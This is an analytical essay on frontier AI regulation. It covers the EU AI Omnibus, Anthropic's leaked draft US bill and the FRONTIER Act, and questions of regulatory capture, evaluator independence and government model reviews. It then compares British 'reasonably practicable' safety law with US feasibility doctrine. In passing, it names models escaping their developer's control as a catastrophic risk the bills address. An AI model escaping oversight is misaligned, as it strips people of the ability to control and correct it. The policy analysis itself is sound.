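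The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July, gives small mid-caps several kinds of relief previously limited to SMEs. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026) puts the limits for these companies at 750 employees and €150 million in annual revenue. They can now use simplified technical documents and scale their quality management to their size. But this relief applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, and companies must still keep "the degree of rigour and the level of protection required". The amendments also postpone the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028 for companies of every size.

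The Omnibus leaves the duties for general-purpose models unchanged, to ACT's disappointment. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum fine for a small mid-cap is now 3% of its turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower. For general-purpose models, the maximum is the higher of the same two amounts. A provider with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined up to €3 million for a breach involving a recruitment tool, but up to €15 million for one involving a model with systemic risk. The Commission must still keep each fine proportionate. The higher limit seems reasonable for dangerous models, because a small company that could never pay for the damage from a disaster has less to lose from causing one.

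## The 2026 fight over US federal rules, and the charge of capture

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI safety, so state laws remained the main American rules. Two competing drafts were circulating, one of them written by Anthropic, a company it would regulate. Politico published Anthropic's draft on 16 October. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, said it would end up burdening startups. Safety advocates said it was too weak and would mainly protect Anthropic.

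### Anthropic's draft bill

*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 37-page draft as unfinished, with an empty findings section and penalties left in brackets. The draft defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, which is the EU's threshold and a tenth of California's. A revenue test of $500 million separates larger developers from smaller ones. The biggest would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days and pay outside evaluators to grade their models every 180 days.

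The Department of Commerce would enforce the law, but to stop a model it would have to petition a federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. No other agency or official could suspend a model. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent. It would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

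Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or to the evaluators. It would have to consider how a suspension might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that nothing requires the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

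States would lose the power to set their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation. This pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, would displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. States would keep their laws on child safety, privacy and consumer protection, but their legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.

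### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had already put forward the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It grew out of a much longer discussion draft from June, and *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the seven weeks between the two fast for Congress. Progress then slowed, and by 17 September eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

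The table compares Anthropic's draft with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Size tests | $500 million in revenue | Large: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
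| Outside evaluators | Register with Commerce and certify themselves | Need a federal licence to assess very large developers |
| Later standards from Commerce | None for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model | Minimum requirements for safety frameworks, reviewed every year |
| State laws on frontier AI safety | Overridden | Overridden |

Under the FRONTIER Act, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year to confirm that it follows its own safety framework. A company with a weak framework could pass this audit by following it faithfully. Only a very large developer must also have a licensed organisation assess whether its safeguards are adequate. A developer with $4 billion in revenue over three years would not need that assessment, so Anthropic's lower revenue test looks stricter on this point.

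The size tests in the FRONTIER Act also require both revenue and spending. A laboratory that had spent $6 billion of its investors' money but sold nothing would not count as large. Anthropic's policy framework (2026), on which it later based its draft, would cover any developer that trains models above 10²⁵ operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. That proposal would probably cover the laboratory, and it would cover a conglomerate with a small AI business only if its spending on AI was high. This avoids two of the oddities in the state laws.

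The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them. The department is supposed to choose levels that cover the developers whose models pose catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient training methods. More efficient training is a reason to lower the compute threshold, but only Congress could do that.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's revenue and competition do not affect how safe its model must be. Safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This makes the requirement proportional to risk, although a developer could still be tempted to exaggerate the benefits.

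### Anthropic's defence and promised revisions

Rijo could not confirm who had written the draft, since it does not name Anthropic. But an Anthropic spokesperson had told Politico that the bill represented "sensible policies" the company had been advocating since June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a fuller defence from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said policymakers had wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the text with a few congressional offices. The text left out some things that Anthropic would eventually like to see in law.

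Cimino said Congress should pre-empt state safety laws only if it passed a very strong federal standard. He compared this with federal law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. He promised to make it clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

Cimino wanted courts to be able to act quickly to block a model in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace dangers, with safeguards against abuse of the power. Mowshowitz replied that workplace safety law is a poor precedent for a danger that could be irreversible, and that even under that law a court can issue a temporary order before the employer has been notified. He wants the government to be able to withdraw a model first and argue about it afterwards.

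Cimino also said that the draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. That is hard to reconcile with the ban on suspension by any other agency. Perhaps an export restriction would not legally count as a suspension, but the government had used one to the same effect in June, so a revised bill would need to clarify whether the ban covers such restrictions.

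On 7 December Amodei said he had not read the text. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said his team had gone beyond its task by writing a complete document, and that its pre-emption language was too broad. He added that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed and that he would join the lobbying himself. Anthropic had apparently not published a revised draft by then.

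### Would the draft keep startups out?

Sacks is complaining about entry-barrier capture, in which established firms obtain rules that keep out competitors. He had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy". The day after the draft leaked, he wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. On 30 November he returned to the compute threshold, about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ operations used for leading models. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he argued richer laboratories could absorb the costs more easily.

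This suspicion fits a pattern that the economist Bruce Yandle described in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). He argued that regulation lasts when it has both moral and self-interested supporters. In his example, a ban on Sunday liquor sales helps bootleggers by closing their legal competitors for a day.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by more. The rivals may then raise their prices or leave the market, which lets the firm charge more or take their customers.

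Suppose a safety law costs every covered developer $20 million a year. That is 40% of revenue for a firm with $50 million in annual revenue, and 0.04% for one with $50 billion. If sales held steady, the large firm could recover the cost by raising prices 0.04%, while the small firm would have to raise them 40%.

But a large firm can still lose money under a law that hurts it less than a small one. If the small firm closes and the large one wins half its customers, the large firm gains $25 million in revenue. At a profit margin of 40%, that adds $10 million in profit, only half the cost of the duty. The large firm breaks even once two such rivals have closed, and it gains if more close or if the law stops one that would have grown into a serious competitor. It also has to share these gains with other large firms.

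The example doesn't fit Anthropic's draft very well, because the revenue test should spare the small firm from the most expensive duties. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the same $20 million would be 4% of revenue, which is noticeable but unlikely to put it out of business. Constantin found that the thresholds in Anthropic's June framework would catch Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta (*Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, 2026).

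Sacks has a stronger case about the compute threshold. If the price of computing fell by 30% a year from 2023 (an invented rate), a training run like GPT-4's, which cost $78 million and exceeded the threshold, would cost about $6.4 million by 2030, and many startups could afford it. The draft also counts later fine-tuning, so it might cover a startup that only adapts a large model. SB 53 leaves that question open too.

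Most of these firms would still earn less than $500 million. The draft would burden "most of Silicon Valley" only if its duties on smaller developers were heavy, or if Congress later removed or lowered the revenue test. Congress could do that, but the risk is a reason to defend the test in future and only a weak objection to the text that Anthropic circulated.

Yandle's pattern also requires "Baptists", who support a rule on moral grounds, but safety advocates attacked the draft. A low compute threshold also has a plausible safety purpose. Anthropic did try to influence the law, but Sacks has not shown that the threshold departs from the public interest, or that Anthropic chose it to exclude competitors.

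### Would the draft protect Anthropic?

The advocates' charge is closer to corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened. Hashim argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators without licences to compete by offering the cheapest, least bothersome audits.

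Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof starts from an account of the public interest, and Anthropic had supplied one in its June framework. The company recommended published standards for evaluators and suggested exploring a licensing system. To prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company picks the least demanding evaluator, it suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. It also said that Congress should pre-empt state law only if the federal regime is at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework.

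The draft kept the pre-emption and left out the standards and the licensing. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model under it. If evaluators were too lenient, the states could not intervene and only Congress could strengthen the rules. This clearly departs from what Anthropic had said four months earlier, and most of the omissions would benefit Anthropic.

Some of the draft's text is evidence against the charge of capture. Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, on models that escape containment and on automated AI research. These would cost Anthropic money. The company also said it took its thresholds for death and damage from California law, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same figures.

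Intent is harder to establish. Hashim sees a company trying to protect itself after "a capricious executive branch" targeted it. Such a company might want a court to check the government even if it had no wish to avoid safety rules. That motive would explain the restrictions on blocking models fairly well, but it doesn't explain why the draft lets evaluators certify themselves. If Amodei's account is right, haste might explain that, although a company is still responsible for what its lobbyists give lawmakers.

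Congress has not adopted the draft, so policy has not shifted, and Anthropic at most attempted corrosive capture. It retreated on pre-emption within days of the leak, which suggests that publicity was an effective check. If the draft had stayed confidential, congressional offices might have treated it as the safety community's preferred bill because of Anthropic's reputation.

Sacks and the advocates could both have been right in principle, since a law can be expensive enough to discourage small firms and too weak to restrain large ones. But there is much better evidence that this draft was too weak than that it was too expensive.

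### How AI companies influence policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), the most direct study of capture in AI policy, reached a similar conclusion about the danger. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande asked 17 experts on US AI policy what capture would look like, which companies were influencing policy and how. The experts mostly worried about an absence of regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some policy goals over others.

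Fifteen of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems lawmakers take up and which solutions they consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned managing the information that reaches officials. Seven each mentioned influence over the media and the deference that officials may show to high-status companies.

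The seventeen interviews can show how influence might work, but not how often it succeeds. The experts reported what they had seen or suspected, and the researchers did not trace particular laws to particular companies. The interviews also predate the disputes of 2025 and 2026. Still, Anthropic's draft is a good example of agenda-setting. Congressional offices that lacked the staff or expertise to write such a bill asked Anthropic for language, which let the company choose the starting point for discussion.

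Other developers do this too. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. Khan (2026) reports in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the blueprint proposed a "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Starting from laws that states have already debated leaves a company less room to invent favourable terms, though companies had also lobbied over those laws.

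Companies and their executives have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that opposes state regulation of AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These figures cover different periods and only part of the spending, so they aren't a reliable measure of how much one side has spent relative to the other.

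Donations alone don't prove capture, but they show that the industry is divided. A united industry could more easily obtain rules that suit all its members. Here, each side has money and a motive to expose the other's self-interest. However, neither side's donors represent the public, and a compromise between them could still be bad.

### Favouritism through official discretion

A company can also gain an advantage when officials apply vague or secret rules case by case. In early June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It asks leading developers to voluntarily submit their most capable models for government cybersecurity tests. Agencies would have up to 30 days to test a model before its release outside the government, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

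On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic blocked access for all users. An analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted that the administration had given no public explanation. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after a review of its national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

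The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the government had created one in practice. OpenAI had also limited the initial release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer may not regard such a request as voluntary after seeing a rival's models become unavailable for more than two weeks.

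The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the testing framework, but it did not disclose the document, the tests or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The Information found in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

Secrecy matters because small differences in treatment can give one company a valuable advantage. Suppose two developers finish similar models on the same day, and officials clear one in 5 days and the other in 30. The first reaches the market 25 days earlier. The delay might be justified if the second model was more dangerous, but outsiders can't check that without knowing the standard and the test results. Officials could use review times to reward a friendly company or punish a critic without changing any written rule.

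Nothing in the public record shows that a competitor asked for the controls on Anthropic. If officials acted on genuine security concerns, the controls were regulation, though badly explained. If they acted out of political hostility, the controls were an abuse of power, but not capture unless a company had pressed for them. Outsiders cannot tell these possibilities apart when officials don't explain their decisions.

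Given this background, Anthropic's wish for a court to decide makes more sense, because a judge has to hear both sides and normally gives reasons. Sacks would avoid approval by officials altogether. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks prefers product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker. Liability leaves less room for favouritism but does little to deter a disaster too large for the company to pay for.

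### Examiners, licensed verifiers and published reasons

Anthropic's framework suggests that a government agency could eventually evaluate models itself. Government examiners would not depend on developers for fees, and they could compare confidential information from several companies. Wei and colleagues also recommend building more technical expertise in government, so that officials rely less on what companies tell them. The main obstacle is staffing, as the EU's small evaluation unit shows. American agencies would have to compete for specialists with companies that pay far more. Examiners also answer to political superiors, so they would do little to prevent a repeat of what happened in June.

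Private evaluators are easier to recruit, but whoever pays them may influence them. Anthropic's draft would let a developer pay its evaluator as long as the amount did not depend on the result, but this condition does not cover the prospect of being hired again. An evaluator that does two $3 million reviews a year for the same client would lose $6 million a year if a harsh report led the client to switch evaluators. If an agency instead assigned each review at random among five qualified evaluators, each would have a one-in-five chance of getting the next review, regardless of what it wrote in the last one.

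The FRONTIER Act relies on licensed evaluators. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. It loses its licence if models it has verified prove inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. The threat of losing the licence gives an evaluator a reason to be strict that Anthropic's draft lacks. However, IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports that the June discussion draft would have shielded licensed organisations from liability, which would have removed one penalty for careless work. Licensing also lets officials decide who may evaluate models, and they could exclude an organisation for being critical.

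Publishing reasons is easier than either remedy and would help with both. If Commerce had to explain why it delayed one model and cleared another, a company could challenge unequal treatment and the public could notice a pattern. Some details would have to stay secret, because describing how a model helps attackers might also help them. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive reports, so that officials outside the federal government can see some of the evidence.

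Anthropic's framework also includes a reasonable compromise on emergencies, in which an agency could restrict a model immediately if catastrophe seemed imminent, but the restriction would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. This would allow the speed Mowshowitz wants while keeping Anthropic's judicial check. Anthropic listed the option in June but did not put it in the draft.

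## "Reasonably practicable" in British safety law

For more than 75 years, British courts have let employers argue that a safety measure would cost too much. The employer has to compare the cost with the danger that the measure would remove, and being small or short of money is not an excuse. People arguing over AI rules often confuse whether a measure costs too much for the danger it removes with whether a developer can afford it.

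### The unsupported road in *Edwards*

The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. Edwards, a miner, died when part of an underground road gave way. That part had no timber supports, although other parts did, according to NEBOSH Revision's *Case Law* (2011). The Coal Board argued that supporting every road would cost too much relative to the risk.

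The Coal Board had to make its mine roads secure only so far as was "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith explained that this means less than "physically possible", and that the mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a safety measure only by showing "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice. If the comparison is close or unclear, the owner has to take the measure.

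*Edwards* was a personal injury claim, as SHP Online's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out. But Parliament used the same phrase in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect their workers and other people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, relies on *Edwards* to interpret the phrase. Engineers usually call the standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

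HSE's guidance to inspectors also covers all-or-nothing arguments like the Coal Board's. Even if a measure costs too much to install everywhere, an employer may still have to install it where the risk is especially high or the work is cheap.

### Which costs count

HSE addresses affordability directly. A firm's "ability to afford a control measure" is not a legitimate factor, and neither is the financial viability of a particular project. HSE says it must give firms a "level playing field", so it cannot take account of their size or financial position. (American workplace regulators, by contrast, consider whether an industry can afford a standard.)

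An employer may count the cost of installing, running and maintaining a safeguard and of training staff to use it. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* rules out "gold plating" and requires the employer to subtract any savings. If a plant has to close while engineers fit the safeguard, the employer can count any production that is permanently lost. If production is only postponed, as when oil stays in the field until the work is finished, the employer can count little more than the interest on the delayed production.

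Those rules would matter for AI, where a pause mainly means lost time. A developer that paused for six weeks could presumably count the income lost in those weeks. It is less clear whether it could also count the loss of customers who left permanently for a rival, because the checklist allows "business losses" from a shutdown but limits lost production to the period of the delay.

A rival's lack of a safeguard would probably not excuse a firm for dropping its own. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of principles drafted with the nuclear industry and its regulators, states that only the risk and sacrifice of a firm's own business are relevant to whether it has complied. A firm that wanted to drop a safeguard because of a rival, as OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses allow, would still have to justify the danger from its own operations.

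### The chemical plant explosion

HSE's checklist includes an example of a chemical plant where an explosion could kill 20 people and injure 340. The estimated chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, so the chance over the plant's 25-year life is 25 ÷ 100,000, or 0.00025. Multiplying this by the monetary value of preventing the casualties gives the expected benefit of eliminating the risk.

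| Casualties | Value of preventing each one | Value of preventing them all | Expected benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 deaths | £1,336,800 | £26,736,000 | £6,684 |
| 40 permanent injuries | £207,200 | £8,288,000 | £2,072 |
| 100 serious injuries | £20,500 | £2,050,000 | £512 |
| 200 slight injuries | £300 | £60,000 | £15 |
| **Total** | | **£37,134,000** | **£9,283** |

The values are in 2003 prices and include human suffering, lost output and medical costs. The sum does not adjust for inflation or give less weight to later years through discounting.

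In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the company would spend no more than £9,283. Under the British test, it multiplies that figure by a disproportion factor, the number of times the cost may exceed the benefit before it becomes grossly disproportionate. HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely here, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. It would have to justify using a smaller factor.

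HSE has no formula for choosing the factor. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE gave to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

The £93,000 limit is the same for a multinational and for a family firm close to bankruptcy. If a £60,000 valve would remove the danger, both have to fit it. In principle, a firm that can't raise the £60,000 has to stop running the process.

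Size can still matter indirectly, through the number of people at risk. Suppose a £60,000 guard would remove a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of death for each worker near a machine, over 25 years. At HSE's values, the benefit is about £334,000 in a factory with 100 such workers and about £6,700 in a workshop with two. With a factor of 3, the workshop would have to spend at most about £20,000, so it might lawfully do without the guard, unless such guards were already standard. The same would apply to a giant company with only two workers near such a machine. A small AI developer can rarely use this argument to justify weaker protection against theft, because its stolen model could endanger as many people as a large developer's.

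### Good practice as the minimum

Most employers never do these sums. Inspectors usually compare an employer's precautions with "relevant good practice", meaning standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law. Sources include official codes, HSE's guidance, standards bodies and trade associations. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) makes good practice the minimum for every employer, and HSE does not normally accept less protection. An employer can't use a cost-benefit analysis to justify doing less, but it may choose another method that is at least as effective.

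Good practice is also the main help for small firms. An employer that follows it doesn't have to estimate probabilities or put a value on injuries, because HSE and others considered those things when they set the standard. The employer still has the same legal duty but avoids much of the fixed cost of working out how to meet it. This relief shrinks as the hazard grows, whatever the firm's size, because HSE expects more rigorous analysis of greater dangers. A small firm with a plant that could explode still has to do most of that analysis.

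HSE decides what counts as good practice through discussion with employers, trade unions, suppliers and others. This gives industry some influence over the minimum standard, but HSE warns that a practice may not be good enough even if the whole industry follows it. Under this approach, dropping a safeguard would not become acceptable just because every AI developer had dropped it.

HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that a high standard doesn't become compulsory just because a few employers have adopted it. An employer may even relax its own standard if it still meets the one HSE accepts. Anthropic's critics would have had less to fear from its 2026 rewrite if such a minimum had applied to its models.

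HSE accepts that an old plant may remain more dangerous than a new one, because refitting it costs more and it has fewer years left to recoup the expense. This favours established firms, which own the old plants, over newcomers, which have to build to current standards. But refitting does cost more, so the allowance is weak evidence of regulatory capture.

### Objections to the test

Some people object to putting any price on a life. HSE replies that the calculation is only one consideration and can't justify an intolerable risk or poor engineering. The disproportion factor also raises the amount a company must spend, so with a factor of 10 it must spend up to about £13.4 million to prevent one expected death. HSE concedes that people will sometimes be hurt even when an employer has done everything the law requires, and that only stopping the activity would prevent this.

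Any decision to stop spending on protection implies a price for what is being protected, even if nobody states it. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) gives an example from outside safety law. The builders of the HS2 railway put up a £100 million tunnel to protect about 300 bats. That is more than £300,000 per bat, or a sixth of the Treasury's value for a human life, and it is hard to imagine anyone choosing that figure openly.

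A more practical objection is that the employer makes the first calculation and has a reason to underestimate the risk. HSE admits that the test requires judgement, but says this flexibility lets employers find better methods. Inspectors can challenge the employer's figures, and the courts make the final decision. This safeguard depends on how well inspectors enforce the law. In *HSE is broke*, an article in a workers' safety magazine, O'Neill (2026) accuses the "cash-strapped regulator" of dramatically reducing enforcement.

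The nuclear industry has the opposite complaint. John Fingleton, an economist who led a government taskforce on nuclear regulation, found that firms often add precautions they consider unnecessary because arguing with the regulator would take more effort. One reactor designer added expensive air filters that cut emissions by a ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. When the Atomic Weapons Establishment argued with the regulator over earthquake protection for a new building, it saved about £94 million and nine months.

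Fingleton recommended that ministers replace gross disproportion with a test of what is "proportionate". He cited a Supreme Court judgment in which Lord Mance called the older phrase "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. The law firm Burges Salmon had lobbied for the change. Writing for the firm in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, Nail (2025) calls the recommended test "substantively identical" to the firm's own proposal. That shows influence but falls well short of proving capture, because the taskforce also gave public reasons that anyone can dispute.

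Under the recommended test, decision-makers would consider whether a measure "might prevent a desirable activity from taking place". This factor could matter a great deal for AI. HSE currently ignores a project's financial viability, but this wording could make it relevant, because a firm could threaten to cancel a worthwhile project if it had to pay for the safeguard.

The UK government has been more cautious. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), it promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for nuclear employers before the end of 2026, while maintaining the level of protection. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports an assessment that only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations had made significant progress by late September. HSE (2025) is separately reviewing its guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001.

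### When nobody knows the probability

HSE's answer for the chemical plant depends on the risk being 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 10,000 the spending limit would be about £930,000, and at 1 in a million it would be about £9,300. HSE acknowledges that uncertainty is generally greatest for unlikely but disastrous events.

An employer has to test how the result of the calculation changes with the inputs. If the inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, a cost less than three times the limit is not a compelling reason to refuse a measure. A £200,000 measure at the chemical plant, about 2.2 times the limit, might therefore still be compulsory. Where an accident could be very serious, HSE also gives sound engineering more weight than arguments about the probability of failure.

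Both replies work better for chemical plants, where engineers can study past failures of similar equipment, than for a biological attack planned with an AI model. Suppose a safeguard costs £50 million a year and would halve the chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. With HSE's value for a life and a factor of 10, the developer has to pay for the safeguard if the annual chance of an attack is above about 1 in 1,300. If experts' estimates range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the most the developer would have to spend ranges from about £670 million a year to £670,000, so a developer free to pick its own estimate could justify either buying the safeguard or going without it.

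The test could still work if the developer had to start from the cautious end of the range and pay for the safeguard unless it produced good evidence that the chance was below 1 in 1,300. An official outside the company would need the power to reject that evidence, as HSE can reject an employer's safety case.

The developer would also need a minimum standard that didn't depend on the probability. In Britain, good practice already serves as this minimum. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* describes it as applying "irrespective of situation based risk estimates". For AI, a regulator could recognise a set of filters and a level of security as good practice for each capability threshold. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to apply them however likely it thought an attack was, and cost would matter only for measures beyond the minimum. A developer that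 couldn't afford the minimum would be in the same position as the family firm that can't pay for its valve.

An AI regulator would have to be careful about raising the minimum. Fingleton reports that the nuclear regulator tightened its radiation targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the danger had not significantly changed. Its target for a member of the public is now less than a hundredth of the dose the average person in Britain receives in a year. An AI regulator that raised its minimum to match whatever the richest developer was doing would similarly raise costs for smaller ones. HSE's guidance gives better reasons for raising a standard, such as new knowledge about the hazard or a fall in the cost of controlling it.

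## Feasibility and hardship exemptions in US workplace and pollution law

American courts let workplace regulators consider whether an industry can afford a safety rule, but not whether each firm can, so a rule may put a badly equipped company out of business as long as the industry survives. Congress, by contrast, lets each small oil refinery apply for an exemption based on its own hardship, and its chances of getting one have depended heavily on who was president.

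### Asbestos and the firms that lagged behind

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the Secretary of Labor to protect workers from toxic materials "to the extent feasible". Congress did not define "feasible". The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave an early and influential interpretation in *Industrial Union Department v. Hodgson* (1974), a case about asbestos dust.

The Secretary had decided to lower the limit from five asbestos fibres per millilitre of air to two, but gave employers until July 1976 to comply, two years later than a federal research institute had recommended. The unions sued, arguing among other things that the Secretary had no right to consider employers' costs.

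The court disagreed, because in ordinary usage a "prohibitively expensive" standard is not feasible. But it added that a standard can be feasible even if it burdens employers and cuts their profits, or even causes the "economic demise" of an employer that has fallen behind the rest of the industry in protecting its workers and so can't afford to catch up in time.

The court was more cautious about harm to the industry as a whole. If only a few leading firms could comply quickly, the Secretary might have to allow more time so that those firms didn't end up with most of the market. The Secretary could also consider whether a rule would leave the industry unable to compete with imports or substitute products.

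Suppose an industry has twenty firms of similar size and a new standard costs each of them $5 million. The standard is probably feasible if seventeen can pay and three close, but probably not, at least for now, if only three can pay. Either way, a struggling firm doesn't get a weaker standard of its own.

The court applied similar reasoning to deadlines. It accepted that a separate date for every employer might be unworkable. But the Secretary had given every industry the same four years, even though some could apparently comply almost immediately. The court told the Secretary to explain or reconsider the uniform deadline, since workers should not be "needlessly exposed" to the extra risk.

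This approach gives established firms less opportunity to use a costly rule against their competitors, but everyone gets less protection while the slower firms catch up. It would be awkward to apply to frontier AI, which has so few developers that almost any expensive requirement could change the competitive structure. If only two of five developers could quickly reach SL4 security, a regulator following *Hodgson* might delay the requirement for all five.

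### Lead and cotton dust

In *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall* (1980), the D.C. Circuit turned its earlier remarks into a test. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets workplace standards on behalf of the Secretary of Labor, had cut the limit for lead in the air to 50 micrograms per cubic metre. The court held that OSHA must make a reasonable estimate of a standard's costs and show that they are unlikely to threaten an industry's existence or competitive structure. A standard can pass this test even if it means "disaster for some marginal firms".

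The court upheld most of the lead standard but found too little evidence that certain industries could meet it, so OSHA (1981) had to reconsider whether the standard was technologically and economically feasible for them. Six industries challenged the new findings. More than a decade into the dispute, the D.C. Circuit (1991) upheld all of the findings except the one that brass and bronze ingot makers could afford the standard.

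The example of the ingot makers shows that whether a rule is feasible can depend on how the regulator defines the industry. A cost that hardly affects metalworking as a whole may wipe out one small branch of it. If AI developers that publish their model weights counted as a separate industry, a rule requiring them to keep dangerous weights secret would threaten that industry's existence, even if every other developer could comply.

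In *American Textile Mfrs. Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), textile manufacturers made a different argument to the U.S. Supreme Court. They argued that OSHA had to show that the benefits of its cotton dust limits justified the costs. Cotton dust causes byssinosis, or brown lung, which can leave mill workers permanently short of breath.

The Court rejected this by five votes to three. It held that "feasible" means "capable of being done", and that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it wrote the law. Congress had put workers' health above every consideration except whether protecting it was achievable. OSHA still had to show that the dust posed a significant risk, but it did not have to put a price on each case of disease.

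This is almost the reverse of British law, which lets a firm refuse a measure if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, but not because the firm can't afford it. An American industry may have to take a very expensive measure with a modest benefit if it can afford to, while a poor industry may get a weaker standard even if its workers are in greater danger.

### What the cotton dust standard cost

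OSHA had no study of what its cotton dust standard would cost. It relied largely on an industry estimate for a less strict standard, and reasoned that this estimate was too high by roughly the extra cost of the stricter one. Justice Potter Stewart dissented because he thought this was speculation rather than evidence.

In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of Congress, compared forecasts with results for several OSHA standards. It found that the cotton dust standard had cost roughly a third of what OSHA predicted, although the industry had feared it would cost more than predicted. Byssinosis also became much rarer.

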